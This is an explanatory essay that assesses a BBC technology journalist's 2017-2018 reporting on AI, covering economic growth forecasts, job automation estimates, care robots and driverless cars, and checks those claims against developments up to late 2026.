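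Accenture's assumptions were also open to question. To estimate how much work machines could take over, Purdy and Daugherty started from the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne's figures on which jobs computers could do. They assumed that businesses would realise half of that potential and that total employment wouldn't fall in the long run. Cellan-Jones had told the Lords days earlier that the Oxford figures were in dispute. He could have told his readers that the £630bn figure was partly based on them, which is a stronger objection than an unnamed economist's surprise. He could also have mentioned that Accenture advises companies on technology, so it profits when they decide they need AI.

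His scepticism about the number has held up well. The British economy grew by about 8% in total between 2017 and 2025, or 1.0% a year, according to the OECD. At the 2.5% a year that Accenture expected without AI, it would have grown by 22%, and at the 3.9% it expected with AI, by 36%. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, and 2035 is still nine years away. Slow growth also doesn't prove that AI has had no effect, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without it.

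By late 2026 there was some sign of AI in the statistics. The ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) put output in July to September 1.9% above a year earlier. The ONS's chief economist, Grant Fitzner, said businesses linked to AI had helped computer programming grow at its fastest rate in three years, according to Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK GDP Growth Reaches 0.7% as Computer Programming Output Rises* (2026) reported that the statisticians couldn't isolate how much of this was due to AI and cloud computing. The OECD forecast growth of only 1.2% in 2027 and 1.3% in 2028, according to Business Quarter's *OECD upgrades UK economic growth forecasts* (2026).

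Accenture's new forecast, *UK Has Potential to Nearly Double Economic Growth* (2024), estimated that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could lift average growth from 1.6% to 3% and make the economy up to 23% bigger by 2038. This time the company specified that the growth figures were averages, and its arithmetic is correct. But the projected gain is about the same as before, the baseline growth rate is lower and the date is three years later.

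### Fast software, slow hardware

Cellan-Jones doubted the review because he thought software was advancing quickly while hardware was slow or even going backwards. He had made the same point to the Lords, telling them that he used to be able to fly to New York in three and a half hours on Concorde and that the Victorians could build a railway in five years. In the article he advised anyone worried about robots to watch them trying to play football.

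The football is good evidence, because it shows that engineers hadn't solved balance and movement. The other examples are weaker. Airlines gave up Concorde because it was expensive to run, and planning and cost delay modern railways at least as much as engineering does. Computer chips and smartphones are hardware too, yet the article credits "rapid advances in processing power" for the progress in AI, and he had himself reminded the peers how fast smartphones spread. He had actually noticed that things people must build, pay for and get permission to use tend to spread more slowly than things they can copy.

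That distinction is useful, but it doesn't support his conclusion as well as he thought. He wrote that law firms might use AI to assess contracts and hospitals to examine scans, but that only an optimist would expect infrastructure, regulation and social attitudes to change quickly. A hospital does need approval and new procedures, but a lawyer or programmer with a laptop needs much less, and a large part of the British economy consists of people working at screens. If software really was advancing quickly, the effects would probably appear first in those jobs, and Fitzner later saw AI's effect in programming.

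Cellan-Jones ends the article by calling himself a cynical old journalist and concluding that "we can afford to relax for a while yet". This was right about growth over the next few years. He also hedged by conceding that the scientists would "no doubt be proved right about AI one day" and recalling that factory owners took decades to reorganise production around electricity.

Cellan-Jones's argument was worse as advice. Training teachers, funding doctorates and opening up public data all take years, so a government that expects a big change in ten or fifteen years has reason to start early. He had himself called those measures sensible. His argument shows that nobody should have expected quick results from them, but it doesn't show that they could wait.

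According to SCC's *AI* (2018), a blog post by an IT supplier, he came back from the CES technology show in Las Vegas in January 2018 still wondering whether AI was a triumph of marketing that had yet to improve the economy or people's lives.

### The guests on *Tech Tent*

On the radio, Cellan-Jones left more of the testing to his guests. On the last *Tech Tent* of 2017, two studio guests agreed that people in the field had trouble defining it. Tabitha Goldstaub, who had co-founded an AI consultancy, said the definition had been "constantly changing since the 1960s". She said computers could beat people at a well-defined task but couldn't follow the logic that a baby can. Azeem Azhar, who wrote a newsletter about AI, thought computers were moving from doing one simple thing well to pursuing "more complex goals in more complex environments".

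Pesenti also appeared, as chief executive of Benevolent AI, to explain how his firm looked for new drugs. Its software searched scientific papers and patents and listed ideas, and scientists chose which to pursue. He said the software was faster and also helped later, when a company had to drop some of its drug candidates, because scientists "become emotionally attached to ideas". Cellan-Jones remarked only that taking serendipity out of science might "raise a few eyebrows".

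A tougher question would have been whether the ideas worked, since producing a list quickly doesn't help much if the drugs on it fail in trials, as most drug candidates do. In early 2020 the company's researchers identified an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for Covid-19, and it reduced deaths in trials. But in 2023 the company's own eczema drug failed in a trial.

The October article mentioned Pesenti's government review but not his company, and the December article mentioned his company but not the review. Someone who read only one of them wouldn't have learned that he was both advising ministers on AI and selling it.

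Martha Lane Fox, who raised the worries about trust, bias and bots, had a commercial interest too. Cellan-Jones told readers that she was a director of Twitter, where bots were a notorious problem, but his article doesn't record him asking her what Twitter was doing about them.

Of the six people he quoted by name on AI that week, only Luciano Floridi, who dismissed the extinction warning, was an academic. The others included Chris Hoyle, whose company made simulation software for driverless cars, though he was more cautious than most of his industry. The programme drew on business sources even more heavily than the newspapers and broadcasters in the Reuters Institute's study did.

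The edition of 17 August 2018 set a sceptic, Zia Chishti, against a practitioner, Kriti Sharma, who ran AI at the business software firm Sage. The BBC World Service's *Will AI Ever Understand Us?* (2018) lists Cellan-Jones as presenter and Sharma as special guest. His article about the programme, quoted at length in an astronomy blog post, *Is AI not really a thing?* (2018), introduced Chishti as "not some contrary pundit" but a computer scientist who had built two multi-billion-dollar businesses, the latest devoted to using AI.

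Chishti said there was nothing "tremendously groundbreaking" in recent AI, which he said ran on the same principles as 40 years before. He regarded DeepMind's Go victory as a marketing exercise. He thought AGI would need machines that understood meaning and context, or were even conscious. He said "nobody serious" thought there had been any progress on that, and "not one person in the field" believed AGI was any closer than it had been two decades earlier.

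Sharma answered by citing DeepMind's work on diagnosing eye disease from scans, which might bring faster treatment to millions of patients. She thought people were "too fixated on creating AI that is as good as humans", when even the smallest businesses could already save money with simpler tools. The eye-scan project was a better answer than another game-playing program would have been, but it was still research. The blogger, who had nothing to sell, agreed with both of them, explaining that astronomers' search programs find galaxies quickly but a person still has to check the results because some of the signals are noise.

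The debate was limited because Chishti and Sharma agreed on the biggest question. Both made their living from AI that did particular jobs for businesses, and neither thought AGI deserved much attention. Chishti's claim about "not one person" was also false when he made it, since DeepMind's founders had set up their company to build AGI and thought they were making progress. Cellan-Jones called Chishti's view of AlphaGo cynical, but the long extracts from the article include nobody who disagreed with Chishti about AGI.

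In August 2021, shortly before Cellan-Jones left the BBC, *Tech Tent* looked at a play written with GPT-3 and at the small part AI had played against Covid-19. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, wrote by repeatedly predicting what should come next in a text, and sceptics doubted that this could ever amount to more than fluent imitation. The pandemic was a stricter test of AI than the play, because it showed whether doctors had found AI useful when they badly needed help, whereas a theatre audience may enjoy the odd lines.

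Five years later the doubts about language models look much weaker. By late 2026 general-purpose models built on the same idea had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Chishti was broadly right that the principles were old, but wrong to infer that they couldn't lead to anything more general. One model can now write software, prove theorems and translate, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. Azhar's modest remark in 2017 about more complex goals was a much better forecast. None of this shows that the models are conscious, but they didn't need to be conscious to do this work.

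## What did he say about robots, jobs and driverless cars, and was he right?

In an early television report, *Are robots a real threat to jobs?*, Cellan-Jones covered a warning from Oxford University and the accountancy firm Deloitte that automation could eliminate just over a third of Britain's jobs within two decades, with low-skilled, low-paid workers suffering most. In October 2017 he told a Lords hearing that the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, had brought a similar estimate down to "7% or 8%".

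In 2015 *Will a robot take your job?*, by Stylianou, Nurse and colleagues, turned the Oxford research into an online quiz for the BBC. Readers typed in a job title to see how likely it was that computers could do the job within two decades. The page had 1.3 million views on its first day, according to the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a document the university wrote to show the influence of its research. In it, Cellan-Jones calls the original paper one of the most influential studies of our time. He was right, since President Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England both used its method. But the BBC's quiz was part of that influence, and the influence doesn't show that the study was accurate.

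### Where the figures came from

The economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne published the original paper in 2013. With the help of AI experts, they sorted 70 occupations into those that computers could take over and those that they couldn't. From an American government database they took scores for how much each occupation relied on nine skills, such as persuasion, originality and manual dexterity. They trained a program to predict the 70 classifications from these scores, then used it to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Occupations above 70%, which they counted as high risk, employed 47% of American workers. Researchers got the British figure of 35% by matching the American occupations to their nearest British equivalents.

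Frey and Osborne tested the program by hiding some of the 70 verdicts and having it predict them, which it did well. This shows that the program had learned the experts' opinions, but not that the experts were right. It rated waiters as at risk, though the experts had labelled them safe. The University of Oxford thought the later spread of ordering tablets in American restaurants partly supported the program's prediction, but a tablet can only take the order, and someone still has to bring the food.

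The 47% was an estimate of the share of people working in occupations that machines could probably take over. As Lord Giddens, a sociologist on the Lords committee, pointed out, it was not a forecast of how many workers would actually become unemployed. Whether employers would buy the machines depends on their price, workers' wages, the law and what customers will accept. The figure also leaves out any new jobs. Many journalists confused jobs that could be automated with jobs that would be lost. ScienceAlert, writing about the BBC quiz, told telephone salespeople that there was a 99% chance their job would "go to a robot in the next 20 years". The quiz itself used the more careful phrase "could be automated", but its title encouraged the same mistake.

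### Why the OECD's number was so much lower

In their 2016 OECD paper, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn started from the fact that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used survey data in which individual workers described their tasks, instead of giving a whole occupation one score.

Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 bookkeepers. Forty of them only enter figures, and a computer has a 95% chance of being able to do their jobs. The other 60 also meet clients and argue with the tax office, so the chance for them is 60%. The average for the occupation is 74%, which is above Frey and Osborne's threshold for high risk, so their method puts all 100 at high risk. If we score each person separately, only 40 are at high risk.

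Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk on average across 21 countries, and 10% in Britain. Cellan-Jones's "7% or 8%" was slightly too low, but close enough for a figure quoted from memory. A follow-up OECD study in 2018 raised the average to 14%.

The lower number is less reassuring than it sounds. If software does half the work of each of those 100 bookkeepers, it hasn't fully replaced anyone, but their employers may decide they need only 50. Or bookkeeping may become so cheap that many more firms want it, and all 100 keep their jobs. We can't predict which will happen from a count of fully automatable jobs.

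The OECD's researchers also built on Frey and Osborne's scores, so both estimates would be wrong if the original experts had misjudged what computers would be good at, as they probably had. In the Oxford study, workers were safer if they were highly paid, highly educated or in jobs that needed originality. Language models have since taken on a good deal of that work, while robots still struggle with many manual jobs. Osborne partly anticipated this when he warned a House of Commons committee in 2016 that even creative jobs might be at risk in the long term.

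Cellan-Jones was less accurate about the quiz than about the OECD. He told the peers that politicians "came out okay" and barmen "pretty well". The quiz had no figures for politicians, and bartenders scored 77% in Frey and Osborne's table, which made them high risk. He was joking again when he agreed with Sarah O'Connor that journalists were doomed, but nobody corrected him, though reporters had scored only 11%.

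### Tasks, professions and bank tellers

His main argument about jobs at the hearing was that machines remove tasks more than professions. He said studies of the previous 20 years had found "not entire professions wiped out but certain tasks". He called the law "a perfect example", saying that machines were doing more of the dull work and lawyers were finding new things to do.

O'Connor had just described a case of this that is less comforting for junior lawyers. She had visited a law firm whose AI read through the documents in big company takeovers and flagged possible problems for senior lawyers. Previously, 20 junior lawyers would have sat in a room for two nights, drinking Red Bull and reading every page. The senior lawyers had lost one task, but it may have been a large part of the juniors' job and part of how they learned it.

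Cellan-Jones then offered "the classic line" that there were apparently more American bank tellers than 20 years before, despite the cash machine. He admitted that he wasn't sure where the line came from. Its best-known source is the economist James Bessen, who found that the number of tellers rose slightly between about 1980 and 2010 while cash machines spread. The machines cut the number of tellers a typical city branch needed from about 20 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

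The story is true, but it was out of date when Cellan-Jones told it. The number of American tellers peaked in the late 2000s, then fell to about half a million by 2016 and about 350,000 by 2023. Customers had started banking on their phones, which reduced the need for both branches and tellers. The example shows that automating part of a job can raise employment for decades, but that this can stop when a different technology makes the rest of the job unnecessary. Giddens also objected on the spot that more jobs in one trade is "not the same as net new jobs" across an economy.

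Cellan-Jones thought the threat to jobs was exaggerated, and over his own timescale he was right. About three-quarters of working-age people in Britain had a job in 2025, slightly more than in 2014. The two decades covered by the Oxford–Deloitte study aren't over, but far fewer than a third of jobs have gone.

The direction is harder to judge. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom also hurt young programmers in those years, so AI may not explain the whole fall. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on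 pay or hours. Both results could be right if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners before they cut anyone's pay, as the example of O'Connor's law firm suggests. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do much more work on their own.

### A robot that never loses its patience

Cellan-Jones was much less relaxed about lifelike care robots. He told the peers about a Chinese roboticist who had shown off a machine with "an incredibly lifelike face and gestures" at an event. The inventor wanted to put it in care homes and thought it would be particularly good with Alzheimer's patients, because it could listen to the same story a hundred times "and not lose its rag". Cellan-Jones called this "a rather horrific vision".

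O'Connor had given the committee a more practical objection. A carer has to help someone out of bed and hold them without bruising them, and robots couldn't even tie shoelaces or pick soft fruit without crushing it. She concluded that robots would "never" do the work. That was too strong, because she was mostly describing the robots of 2017, and engineers may eventually build gentler ones. Cellan-Jones, like Margaret Boden, worried about leaving lonely people with a machine for company, an objection that doesn't depend on how good the robot is.

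But the roboticist had a point, because patience is valuable to someone with dementia and tired carers run out of it. A lot depends on whether the robot supplements or replaces human visitors, and on whether the patient understands what it is. Cellan-Jones gave the peers his reaction but didn't discuss any of this.

### Cars that drive up trees

He told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that, on driverless cars, "we have been far too optimistic in thinking how quickly we will get there". According to the transcript, he was "pretty sceptical" that the revolution would happen at all. If it did, Britain would have to think about the design of its cities, about insurance and about when drivers could take their hands off the wheel. In his October 2017 article, he concluded that if the cars were slow to arrive, the robots' threat to jobs was exaggerated too. That conclusion holds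 for taxi drivers, but slow progress on driverless cars doesn't show that the threat to office workers was exaggerated.

In October 2016 Cellan-Jones wrote for the BBC that people would have to decide whether a driverless car should protect its passengers or pedestrians. A month later he presented *The Promise And Perils Of Data*, an edition of the BBC's *Tech Tent* that covered why insurers wanted data from the cars.

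Four weeks after the Lords hearing, Waymo, the driverless car company that Google started, announced that it was running cars in Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody behind the wheel. Cellan-Jones presented the BBC's programme about it, *Waymo Hails Driverless Taxi*. The accompanying article in the *Tech Tent* series said that autonomous cars "could be with us sooner than we thought". It also said that a Waymo engineer would sit in the back and that the cars would keep to designated routes. Paul Newman, the studio guest, "naturally" shared the industry's optimism, since he had founded a driverless car company. This was good reporting because it took the advance seriously and gave readers the information to discount the sales pitch.

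The transport writer Christian Wolmar disagreed, arguing that because a driverless car has to stop if someone stands in front of it, pranksters could cause gridlock and robbers could trap the occupants. He was right about the weakness. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. But this nuisance didn't stop the companies from expanding.

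The best technical explanation came that December, when Cellan-Jones featured Chris Hoyle, the simulation engineer, on *Tech Tent*. Developers train driverless cars partly in simulators, where crashes hurt no one. Hoyle said that the simulated world could be too perfect. A straight road narrows to a point in the distance, much as a pine tree does at the top, so a system trained on perfectly straight roads may learn that this shape means "road" and try to drive up the tree.

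The other problem Hoyle raised was prediction. AI might already beat people at recognising images, he said, but it was poor at working out what would happen next. A human driver who hears a siren knows that an ambulance will soon need to get past. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road settle who goes first with a small gesture. A driverless car would have to predict what other people want to do while they try to predict what it will do. Hoyle's best guess was that driverless cars would take to the road in 2027, while the British government was aiming for 2021.

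Another guest, Andreas Herrmann, who co-wrote a book on autonomous driving, was even more pessimistic. In May 2018 he told the BBC's *Tech Tent* that London might be 30 years away from fully autonomous driving. He thought European cities lacked the space for special lanes, and that carmakers would struggle with cars that drove themselves only some of the time, because a person who has stopped paying attention needs time to take over again.

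### The roads in late 2026

The government missed its 2021 target by years. On 3 September 2026 Uber and the British company Wayve began selling rides in self-driving cars in London, but the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) reported that a person still sat behind the wheel, ready to steer or brake. The following month, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that no European city yet had a fully driverless passenger service, though several cities in America and China did.

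Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explained that the immediate obstacle in London was legal. Uber and Wayve used ordinary private hire licences, which require a licensed driver who is legally responsible for the car even while the software is driving. Since 15 May operators have been able to apply for a permit to remove the driver, but by early September none had completed even the first stage in London. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, must also consent. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blamed infighting at TfL and a power struggle at City Hall as well as "tech hiccups".

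In America, by contrast, Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020, three years after the Lords hearing. By March 2026 it provided 500,000 paid rides a week across ten American markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By Waymo's own analysis of 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when the cars arrived there, expressed doubts about such claims to the London Assembly's committee, which wasn't convinced that the results would carry over to London.

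Cellan-Jones was right about the date in Britain and that regulation would hold driverless cars back. He was wrong to doubt that they would come at all. His worry about infrastructure was largely misplaced, as was Herrmann's about special lanes, because Waymo's cars use ordinary streets.

Hoyle's prediction of 2027 is harder to judge because, at least in Cellan-Jones's account, he didn't define what would count as fulfilling it. If driverless taxis in Phoenix count, his date was about seven years too late. For Britain he may be almost exactly right, since the full Automated Vehicles Act is due to take effect in the second half of 2027. If he meant cars that can drive anywhere, 2027 is much too early. Waymo's 270 million miles are less than a hundredth of one per cent of what Americans drive in a year.

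His reasons have held up better than any of the predicted dates. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, and about "disjointed interactions with emergency services". Nine years after Hoyle gave the example of the ambulance, driverless cars still couldn't reliably handle that situation.

The committee also heard from London's private hire drivers, who said they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. Slow progress on driverless cars had protected them since 2017, as Cellan-Jones expected, and for now each of Wayve's cars on Uber still has a paid driver. But the operators want permits to run cars without drivers, and the committee has urged TfL to seek money to help the private hire drivers through the change.
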